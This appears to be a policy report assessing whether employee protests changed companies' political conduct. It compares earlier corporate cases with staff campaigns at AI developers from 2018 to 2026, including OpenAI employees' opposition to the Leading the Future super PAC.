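Microsoft's staff fund its PAC through voluntary donations but do not choose who receives the money. According to GeekWire's *Microsoft resumes political spending despite ongoing employee concerns*, Microsoft suspended the PAC's donations in July 2019 because of employees' concerns and resumed them that October, saying it now took advice from an employee group.

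After January 6, some employees wanted Microsoft's PAC to stop funding the members of Congress who had objected to certifying the election, and others wanted Microsoft to close the PAC. Brad Smith defended the PAC at a staff meeting, where he disclosed that 20% of its donations to members of Congress over the previous four years had gone to people who later objected, according to the transcript Microsoft (2021) published.

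Microsoft then held six listening sessions, which about 300 employees attended. *Changes to political giving* (Humphries, 2021), a published email from the company's head of US government affairs, announced that during the 2022 election cycle the PAC would give nothing to the objectors or to state officials who had supported the objections. Employees who did not want to fund candidates could instead give to a new initiative supporting voting rights and campaign finance reform. Microsoft also added "Stakeholders Voluntary" to the PAC's name.

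The suspension seems to have lasted as long as Microsoft had promised. ProPublica's *PAC Contributions from to Scalise For Congress* lists no Microsoft donations between July 2020 and July 2023 to Steve Scalise, a House Republican leader who had objected. Microsoft's PAC then gave him $5,000, and another $5,000 in March 2024, but an entry of minus $5,000 that September suggests one payment was reversed. By CREW's count, Microsoft had given $102,500 to 36 people in a group that includes the objectors and some later candidates.

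The employees who wanted only a temporary penalty got it, but the PAC stayed open although others wanted it closed. The lasting change was in procedure. The PAC's steering committee now includes a member of the employee advisory council, according to Microsoft's *Public policy engagement*. That member can object before a donation goes out, but is only one of the committee's members.

### Disney and the Florida schools bill

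In early 2022 Florida's legislature passed a bill to restrict teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity in schools, which opponents called the "Don't Say Gay" bill. Disney, one of the state's largest private employers, had taken no public position. It had given nearly $250,000 to Florida legislators, according to Cartoon Brew. Employees criticized the company on social media, and staff at its Pixar animation studio released an angry statement.

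Disney's chief executive, Bob Chapek, first announced the company's opposition at its annual meeting on March 9, after both chambers had passed the bill. He said Disney's leaders had opposed it "from the outset" but had chosen not to do so publicly (Michigan Public, 2022). Two days later he apologized to staff, paused all political donations in Florida and promised a new framework for political giving. Employees responded with an open letter listing further demands, and they planned a walkout for March 22 (Fortune, 2022).

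Chapek also faced pressure from outside Disney. Shortly before the apology, the Human Rights Campaign, a large gay rights group, refused a $5 million donation from the company until it did more about the bill, according to TheWrap's *Disney CEO Pauses All Florida Political Donations, Apologizes to Staff*.

Governor Ron DeSantis signed the bill that month. The state then punished Disney for opposing it by taking control of the special district that governed the land around Disney World, which led to almost two years of litigation. A March 2024 settlement ended the state court dispute, according to ABC News' *With deal done, Disney withdraws lawsuit, ending last conflict with DeSantis*.

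In April and May 2024, Disney gave more than $87,000 in nonmonetary contributions to Florida politicians and committees, according to The Deep Dive's *Is the Disney-DeSantis Feud Really Over?*. Metro Weekly's *Disney is Donating to Republicans Who Voted for “Don’t Say Gay”* (2024) reported that the recipients included several Republicans who had voted for the law. Disney had stopped its donations for about two years and resumed them within weeks of the settlement, which suggests the company wanted to repair its relationship with the state.

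Employees at an AI lab could face the same problem if they persuaded it to oppose powerful politicians. The politicians can retaliate against the company, and its executives may conclude that they should have stayed quiet. Li and DiSalvo warn that pressure over visible donations could also lead companies to "go dark". In the United States, that could mean giving through 501(c)(4) groups, which would make the money harder for employees to find.

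### Amazon's climate campaign

Amazon's employees asked for changes to both its business and its politics. In April 2019 a group called Amazon Employees for Climate Justice published an open letter asking for a company-wide climate plan. More than 8,000 employees eventually signed the letter, and some also used their Amazon shares to propose a resolution, which shareholders voted down at the annual meeting. In September the group called for a walkout and demanded that Amazon reach zero emissions by 2030, stop providing customized cloud services that helped companies extract oil and gas, and stop funding politicians and lobbyists who denied climate change.

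On September 19, the day before the walkout, Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, announced that the company would reach net-zero emissions by 2040 and had ordered 100,000 electric delivery vans. The employees had won a public target, though its deadline was ten years later than they wanted. Amazon kept its oil and gas customers and made no commitment to stop the political funding.

In April 2020 Amazon fired two of the group's leaders, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, after they publicly criticized conditions in its warehouses during the pandemic. Amazon said they had repeatedly broken internal policies. Officials at the National Labor Relations Board concluded in 2021 that the firings were illegal retaliation, and Amazon agreed to a settlement that included back pay. Cunningham and Costa had spoken about colleagues' working conditions, which federal labour law covers, as well as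 about the climate.

The climate pledge remained in place after the dismissals. Amazon later reported that it had bought enough renewable energy to match all the electricity it used in 2023, but its total reported emissions were higher that year than in 2019. The 2040 target alone does not show that the campaign reduced Amazon's emissions.

### Nicotine research at Philip Morris

Scientists at Philip Morris had strong evidence that what the tobacco industry said didn't match what it knew, but they couldn't close the gap. In 1980 the company hired the psychologist Victor DeNoble to help find a nicotine substitute less harmful to the heart. DeNoble and his colleague Paul Mele found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to get nicotine, a sign that the drug could be addictive.

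Philip Morris made DeNoble withdraw a paper on the experiments from a scientific journal in 1983. It closed the laboratory the following year, and both men lost their jobs. Confidentiality agreements kept them from discussing the work publicly for about a decade, while the industry kept disputing that nicotine was addictive and fighting regulation.

In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Philip Morris, testified to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. DeNoble and Mele testified two weeks later, after Philip Morris released them from their agreements. Their testimony helped inform the public, but it took lawsuits to change the industry's conduct. In a 1998 settlement with 46 states, the largest companies agreed to pay more than $200 billion over 25 years and to close the Tobacco Institute, their lobbying organization.

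### Conditions that recur

The table separates changed statements from changed acts, and both from changes that lasted.

| Case | Changed statement | Changed act | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner benefits, 1990–2004 | Yes | Yes, at more than 200 large companies | Yes |
| Microsoft's PAC, 2021 | Yes | Yes, for one election cycle | A role for employees in oversight, but no ban on the donations |
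| Disney in Florida, 2022 | Yes, after the bill had passed | Yes, donations stopped | No, they resumed after about two years |
| Amazon and the climate, 2019 | Yes | Partly | The climate target, but no known change in political funding |
| Philip Morris, 1980s | No | No | No |

At Microsoft, Disney and Amazon, employees objected while people outside the company were demanding much the same thing, so it is hard to tell how much the employees achieved. The tobacco companies had faced outside pressure since at least the 1960s, and it was not enough on its own.

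The concessions were usually small compared with the company's business. Microsoft's PAC could give a candidate at most $5,000 per election, so the company lost little by suspending some donations except access to the politicians. Disney's donations were also small for a company of its size, and its pause ended after the wider dispute had become expensive. Philip Morris, by contrast, would have had to admit that its main product was addictive. For a lab, dropping its opposition to a safety law that would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars is probably closer to that admission than to Microsoft's suspension of donations.

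Sympathetic managers also helped, and at Tilcsik's agency the believers became managers themselves. Smith defended the PAC but told Microsoft's staff that he took the objections to the election seriously. But no one above DeNoble was both able and willing to publish his findings.

There is less evidence that staff who are hard to replace have more success in changing a company's conduct. Pixar's animators and Amazon's engineers had more bargaining power than most workers, but none of these studies compares them with colleagues who had less. Specialized knowledge did not save DeNoble's job, because Philip Morris no longer wanted the research he was good at. An AI lab that needs a researcher's work has more reason to listen, but it may offer that researcher more money or freedom without changing its lobbying.

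## What have staff protests at AI developers changed since 2018?

Staff at AI developers have protested publicly since 2018, mostly about military contracts, company governance and the speed of AI development. They have rarely asked an employer to lobby differently, but their campaigns are useful evidence of how much pressure it takes to win concessions from an AI company and how long those concessions last.

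### Google and Project Maven

In March 2018 *Gizmodo* revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify people and objects in drone footage. By early April more than 3,000 Google employees had signed a letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the total later passed 4,000. They asked Google to cancel the contract and to adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". About a dozen employees resigned.

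On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. Six days later Pichai published the AI Principles, which included the pledge not to build weapons, but he said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. Google therefore met the employees' first demand after a delay and their second only in part.

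The contract was small for Google. According to internal emails that reporters obtained, it was worth about $15 million at first and could have grown to $250 million a year. But in October 2018 Google also dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. Google would have had little reason to withdraw if it had adopted the principles only for show.

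The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. Google gradually returned to military work, and in December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. It also became less tolerant of protest. When employees held sit-ins in April 2024 over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, Google fired 28 people the next day and more the following week.

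Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two senior executives, argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values. The pledge had lasted more than six years and had affected at least one large decision. But Google's executives had written it and could withdraw it without the agreement of the staff who had demanded it. Withdrawing it removed any conflict between the company's principles and future weapons work.

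### Microsoft's refusal and two early studies

Microsoft refused a similar demand in February 2019, when more than 200 employees asked it to cancel a $479 million contract to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from the institutions of elected governments. Two years later the Army gave Microsoft a production contract for the headsets worth up to about $22 billion.

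*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) surveyed six years of campaigns by AI researchers and engineers to pressure employers, governments and each other. Belfield compared the campaigners with expert communities that influence policy through shared beliefs, and with workers who bargain with an employer. He attributed the campaigns' successes to a coherent shared culture and strong demand for scarce skills, and warned that future campaigns would depend on both. Scarcity is not always enough, however, since Microsoft also employed scarce engineers and still refused its staff's demands.

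*The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2021) examines a decade of workers' protests over AI and divides the process of dealing with a harm into three steps. Someone identifies the harm, someone with authority decides what to do about it, and the company responds. Workers claimed a say in the decision on the grounds that the technology affected them, that they had helped to make it, or that they knew from close experience how it worked.

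These grounds support a protest about a product better than one about lobbying. An engineer can object to the use of a system she helped build, but she had no part in writing her employer's letter on a safety bill. Her best ground for objecting to the letter would be that she knows whether the tests in the bill are practical.

Neither study estimates how often protests succeed, and both cover only campaigns that became public.

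### OpenAI's staff and the board

In November 2023 OpenAI's staff won their main demands, but they were opposing the board responsible for the company's mission. Within three days of the board dismissing Sam Altman, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and Altman and Greg Brockman, who had quit in protest, returned.

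The signers accused the directors of telling executives that the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". They took this as evidence that the board was unfit to oversee OpenAI. But the nonprofit board existed to put the mission ahead of the company, and the Charter promised a primary duty to humanity, so a director could reasonably think that the company should not survive in some circumstances. Both the staff and the board appealed to the mission, but the staff had more power.

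*OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023) attributes Altman's return to the threat of losing the staff. Employees had job offers from Microsoft and from the chief executive of Salesforce, who promised to match their pay. The chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, lost his board seat even though he had changed sides and signed the letter. Two independent researchers, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, also lost theirs. Hetzner reported that observers considered the new directors, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, friendlier to investors.

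Altman was still chief executive three years later. No other staff protest at an AI developer has worked as quickly or completely, but OpenAI's largest investor wanted the same outcome as the employees. The protest is weak evidence that the same employees could make OpenAI accept a costly safety law, and better evidence that a united staff can defeat a board, even one trying to restrain the company.

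### Two letters in 2024

On June 4, 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The signers objected that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

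- no agreements that forbid criticism of a company over risks;
- an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization;
- a culture that allows open criticism;
- no retaliation against people who make risk-related information public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed on the importance of rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline. It had dropped its restrictive exit terms a few weeks earlier, and it published its policy on raising concerns that October. A year later, California's SB 53 required large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Much of what the signers wanted has happened, although journalists, legislators and other former employees were also asking for similar changes. The least progress has been on the last principle, since SB 53 does not protect people who take their concerns to the press.

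In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in support of SB 1047. They told him it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. They spoke from close knowledge, making the kind of claim Nedzhvetskaya and Tan describe, and answered the companies' objection that the science was too young for a law.

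The signers from OpenAI, Google and Meta contradicted their companies' public opposition to the bill, while those from Anthropic worked for a company that had cautiously favoured it. None of the three opposing companies changed its position, and Newsom vetoed the bill 20 days after the letter. He signed the narrower SB 53 a year later, but there is no good evidence that the letter influenced him.

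The signers wrote to the governor, who could sign the bill, and did not ask their employers to drop their opposition to it. That made sense with so little time left, but it meant that no executive had to answer them. The letter therefore does not show how OpenAI, Google or Meta would have responded to a direct demand from staff.

### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan under which its nonprofit would give up control of the business. The following April, twelve former employees asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, arguing that OpenAI was abandoning the mission that had attracted them. Less than two weeks later, more than 30 people, nine of them former OpenAI employees, published an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Ex-OpenAI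 employees sign open letter to California AG*. The signers wanted them to stop the restructuring, demand more information from OpenAI and make sure the nonprofit kept control.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the plan would strengthen the nonprofit and give OpenAI a structure like that of Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The organizers pointed out that none of the former employees who had signed the letter worked at Anthropic.

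The campaigners appealed to officials with power over OpenAI. The company needed California's approval to restructure, and Goldman reported that it had to finish by the end of the year to secure all of a $40 billion investment. The attorneys general could therefore impose conditions that former employees had no power to demand. Many of those former employees could speak freely because OpenAI had released them from its exit agreements the year before.

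On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. They let the restructuring go ahead in October, on conditions that included the following:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
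- The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model.

OpenAI still removed its old cap on investors' profits, but the nonprofit kept control, which was the campaign's main demand. These conditions create legal duties that OpenAI cannot drop as easily as Google dropped its weapons pledge. They had been in force for just over a year by December 2026.

It is uncertain how much of this the former employees achieved, because Musk was also suing and, two weeks before the open letter, a coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups had asked the state's attorney general to intervene. The former employees could add knowledge of what OpenAI had told its staff about the nonprofit's purpose.

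### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its bans on the military using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking their own leaders to refuse the same demands. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes them as saying that the government's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand," because they believed it was trying to make each company fear that its rivals would give in.

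The signers were challenging a reason labs often give for not acting alone, that a less careful rival would take their place. If staff at rival labs could commit their employers to the same limits, no lab would lose business by keeping them, but the staff had no power to do this. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February, within days of the letter, and Altman said it contained similar limits. After criticism from staff and the public, he admitted that OpenAI had rushed, and he announced stronger wording on domestic surveillance. *The Information* reported that Google signed an agreement for classified work in April.

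Curi reports that researchers at Anthropic also made it harder for the company to reach a deal with the Pentagon. That fits Belfield's point about bargaining power. But Anthropic's leaders had already defended the same limits, so the researchers were partly holding them to their own position.

### The petition to pace the frontier

A much larger statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on July 28. One early version had 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, and Willison (2026) reported a total of 1,324 five days later. The signers warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" that progress.

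The petition's signers did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had spoken to many of them and said they did not want a pause, but wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to check that everyone complied (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some signers went further in comments attached to the petition. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing mechanisms for a verified slowdown before the government got involved.

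The petition's signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so it was hardly a revolt against management. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it by the following day, as Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It named no bill and required no immediate sacrifice, so executives could easily support it. It may still have mattered to the staff, who learned how many people at rival companies shared their worry.

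Events in the same month make the petition's effect hard to measure. A week before it appeared, OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which Altman said had forced the company to pause training. OpenAI then told reporters that on August 28, one month after the petition, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

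### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on training AI models, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had signed the July petition, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought nobody else would act responsibly.

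Coxon gave up his first Anthropic equity by resigning after four months, two months before he would have received it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though he still had equity in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later. His resignation was a warning about the race and did not expose any particular breach of Anthropic's promises.

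Several colleagues supported Coxon publicly while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

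Hubinger's support makes it harder to dismiss Coxon as a newcomer who had misunderstood the company, but it does not prove that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and he stressed that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about AI systems that help build more capable successors.

In its official reply, Anthropic defended itself but partly agreed with the criticism. A spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The spokesperson added that the industry should adopt a lawful and verifiable way for companies to pace the release of powerful models together.

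Within days, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the pace at which they improve AI models so that work on the risks has time to keep up. He told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) pointed out that they agreed mainly on the danger. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

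Coxon's resignation may have affected the timing of Amodei's essay, but it probably did not create the policy. Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause mechanism in June, and Amodei had signed the petition in July. In the essay, Amodei attributes his change of mind to developments over the previous few months, beginning with how fast AI had advanced since the summer.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead may lose less than its rivals from a slowdown that applies to everyone, so Amodei's proposal could serve Anthropic's interests even if his concern is sincere.

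In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation and lists steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the principles include outside testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies with employee-like access, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Unlike the petition, these proposals are specific enough for critics to compare with Anthropic's lobbying on particular bills.

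Coxon reached a far larger audience than earlier critics. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts had more than 100 million views overnight. When Jan Leike made a similar complaint on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, his post drew about 6 million. Lichtenberg thinks much of the difference was due to timing, because the public had turned against data centres in the months before Coxon's posts. He also warns that repetition can make a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true. The number of views is therefore a poor measure of both the danger and the change at Anthropic.

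### Grading the outcomes

The table uses the same three grades as the one for protests outside AI. A change counts as lasting if it stayed in place for at least a year.

| Case | Changed statement | Changed act | Lasting change | Did it concern political conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Maven, 2018 | Yes | Yes, Google let the contract lapse | For more than six years, until Google dropped the weapons pledge | No |
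| Microsoft's Army headsets, 2019 | No | No | No | No |
| Altman's return, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | Partly | Partly, OpenAI published a reporting policy | Yes, with help from California law | No |
| Letter for SB 1047, 2024 | No | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | Yes | Yes, the nonprofit kept control | Yes, for just over a year so far | No, though state officials decided the outcome |
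| Pentagon letter, 2026 | Partly | Partly, OpenAI strengthened its contract wording | Too early to tell | Marginally |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Yes, though executives already agreed | None clearly due to the petition | Too early to tell | Yes |
| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | Possibly | None clearly due to the resignation | Too early to tell | Marginally |

The Pentagon letter was mainly about contracts, although the companies' answers could influence government policy on military AI. Coxon also accused executives of sounding calmer in the press than in private, which would be a matter of political conduct if they gave legislators the same calmer account.

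Only the SB 1047 letter and the petition clearly concerned what companies wanted from government. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, so the staff who signed it were not trying to reverse their employers' lobbying. But some signers of the SB 1047 letter publicly contradicted their employers on the bill, and those companies kept opposing it until the governor vetoed it.

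## Did employees change OpenAI's political conduct in 2026?

When AI employees supported SB 1047 in 2024, they wrote to the governor and asked nothing of their employers. In 2026, some of OpenAI's staff pressed their own executives about politics. By mid-June, the company had publicly distanced itself from the super PAC Leading the Future, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told colleagues that he did not plan to give the group more money. The company also began to support stricter bills than it had the year before. But the public was turning against AI over the same months, and Brockman had doubts of his own, so judging how much the staff achieved requires looking closely at the dates.

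### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with over $100 million in promised funding. It copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to help friendly candidates in both parties and defeat hostile ones. Josh Vlasto, one of the new group's two leaders, was also a spokesman for Fairshake (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz*). The other, Zac Moffatt, runs a conservative consulting firm. In a joint statement, they promised to counter a "vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and create a patchwork of regulation.

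Brockman and his wife Anna pledged $50 million, half for 2025 and half for 2026. They paid the first half. Federal filings show that each gave $12.5 million, according to Fearn's *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each.

The network has a super PAC for each party and a 501(c)(4) group, Build American AI. In 2025, Leading the Future and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws. OpenAI had supported the moratorium on state laws that year, so it and the super PAC wanted much the same thing from Congress. Leading the Future denies opposing all regulation, and told reporters that it supports federal rules and objects only to policies that would stifle innovation.

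### From the first complaints to the reversal

Staff complained about Brockman's gift in February 2026. Some employees saw the donations as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation. That same month, Leading the Future told *The New York Times* that a second $25 million from Brockman and his wife would arrive by the end of March. Stan reported that it had not arrived by the end of June.

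In May, employees met Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. One of them told the news site Transformer that the meeting was tense and that staff pressed the company to clarify its relationship with the super PAC Leading the Future (*OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). Staff had also complained to Lehane's team about some of OpenAI's own policy positions.

OpenAI responded publicly on June 1. It denied having given money to any super PAC and wrote that it did not direct Leading the Future or "have visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group spoke for it. It described Brockman's support as personal. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), an article based on internal Slack messages, reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had shown employees a preview of the post that day.

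Some employees welcomed the statement. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with it and disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, was glad to have something to show congressional staff, which suggests that the super PAC had been hindering employees' own conversations with Congress.

On June 11, Brockman wrote to employees on Slack, "I feel terrible about the fact that LTF keeps reflecting on the company," and added that it had become a distraction for people at OpenAI. He said he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) includes a longer version of the message, in which he also said he had been thinking hard about how to "turn the ship".

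Brockman never announced the decision. *The New York Times* reported it on September 30, almost four months later. Voters in the June primaries, and candidates deciding that summer whether to risk a fight with the super PAC, had no way of knowing that one of its largest donors had stopped giving.

### How separate were OpenAI and the super PAC?

An OpenAI spokesperson told Transformer that Lehane "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up" and has no current involvement. Transformer reported that he was one of several people who advised on creating the whole network, including Build American AI. Lehane has said that he advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way", and that he disliked some of the group's tactics.

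None of this strictly contradicts the June 1 statement, which is in the present tense and says employees are free to advise political organizations in a personal capacity. But the statement named only Brockman and did not mention that the executive in charge of OpenAI's politics had helped the group get started. OpenAI's separate claim that it had not provided "funding or any support" is harder to defend. Advice from the head of global affairs is a kind of support unless he gave it purely as a private citizen, and his job weakens that distinction.

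People in AI policy circles also think Lehane chose Vlasto to help lead the super PAC. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked, but that is weak evidence that he did.

Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, directly contradicted OpenAI's account. He told Transformer in a text message on May 3 that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that "the corporate funders all have a say" but dealt with Moffatt and Vlasto, who ran Leading the Future, which funded his group.

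Both organizations rejected this. A spokesman for Leading the Future said that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto made all the decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. If Leading the Future pays for Build American AI, Brockman's money could have reached Leamer's group without a direct donation from him or OpenAI, and OpenAI's denial would be literally true. That would not settle Leamer's claim that the funders had a say. Published documents neither show nor rule out that OpenAI gave the network instructions.

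Outsiders can easily check the denial about the super PAC, Leading the Future, because it has to report its donors. They cannot check the denial about Build American AI because its donor list is private. The group could settle the matter by publishing the list.

Other executives' donations offer some support for OpenAI's view that Brockman acted for himself. Altman's largest political contributions in 2025 were $7,000 and $6,600, both to Democrats, and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, gave $3,500 to a Republican, according to Gizmodo. If OpenAI had organized its executives' donations, more of them might have been expected to give to Leading the Future. But if the company wanted influence there, it would hardly have needed other donors after Brockman, its president, gave $25 million.

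The formal separation did little to protect OpenAI's reputation. In mid-June, the Associated Press reported on the super PAC's spending under the headline *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Days after OpenAI's statement criticized astroturfing, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor had been running anonymous accounts on X. The Midas Project and the journalist Taylor Lorenz had exposed the accounts.

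### What employees gave

A few OpenAI employees used their own money to oppose the super PAC. Most of the largest gifts either funded Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports AI regulation, or helped Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act.

| Donors | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Seven OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance | More than $215,000 |
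| Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, research engineer | Dream NYC, a super PAC supporting Bores | $200,000 |
| People who listed OpenAI as their employer | The campaigns of Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel | About $220,000 |

The employees' gifts add up to about $635,000, roughly a fortieth of what the Brockmans gave. Cerón Uribe alone gave at least $428,000 of that, so the total reflects one researcher's commitment more than opinion across the company. More employees gave to candidates. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, counted 16 who gave to Bores and 17 who gave to Wiener. Those are still small numbers at a company with thousands of employees, though some who agreed with the donors may not have given because donors' names are public.

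Cerón Uribe had worked since 2022 on ways to reduce the harm AI might do to society. He told WIRED that he feared this research would "have gone to waste" without rules to hold companies accountable. He also said he was glad to find a group pushing back against Leading the Future.

Anthropic employees could support the same candidates without opposing their boss. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, describe Anthropic's workers and executives as in lockstep. By the end of March, Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000, while OpenAI employees had made 162 worth more than $300,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Many of the largest donors at OpenAI appeared to work on safety.

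Hirschman described critics of an organization as either complaining to it or leaving, but these employees stayed and donated to the other side's campaign. Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode, took the donations as a sign that staff felt free to oppose their leaders. OpenAI's policy of treating political gifts as personal protected these employees as well as Brockman, though his gifts are more likely than a research engineer's to be mistaken for the company's position.

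The employees' donations to Guardrails Alliance probably had little to do with Brockman's decision. The group launched on June 18, a week after his Slack message, and *WIRED* reported the donations in July. When the reversal became public, the group attributed it to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. That pressure more likely came from the complaints in February and May than from the group's own fundraising, which had barely begun. In *Guardrails Alliance*, Constantin (2026) reported that the group had about $5 million available at launch, but its filings show receipts of only $741,778 by the end of June. The difference may be unpaid pledges.

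### Illinois and California

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Employees told the company they were disappointed. Within weeks, OpenAI had dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. Its June policy agenda then presented SB 315 as a model for federal law. This is the quickest change of position on a bill in OpenAI's record, and it came in the same weeks as staff complaints about Leading the Future.

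The super PAC's network moved in the same direction. After SB 315 passed and OpenAI endorsed it, Build American AI endorsed it too. Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act while spending millions against the act's sponsor. Another group with money from Andreessen Horowitz had opposed both measures, so the network was moving towards OpenAI's position and away from one associated with its other main backers.

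OpenAI might have influenced the network, as Leamer's remark about funders suggests. Brockman's wish to "turn the ship" could also mean that he was trying to change the super PAC's course, although he may only have meant repairing the damage to OpenAI. If he could change its course, that would be hard to reconcile with the claim that Moffatt and Vlasto decided everything. The network may also have endorsed these measures simply to look more moderate. The legislatures had already passed them, so it gave up nothing by endorsing them, and it continued to fund candidates who opposed strict regulation.

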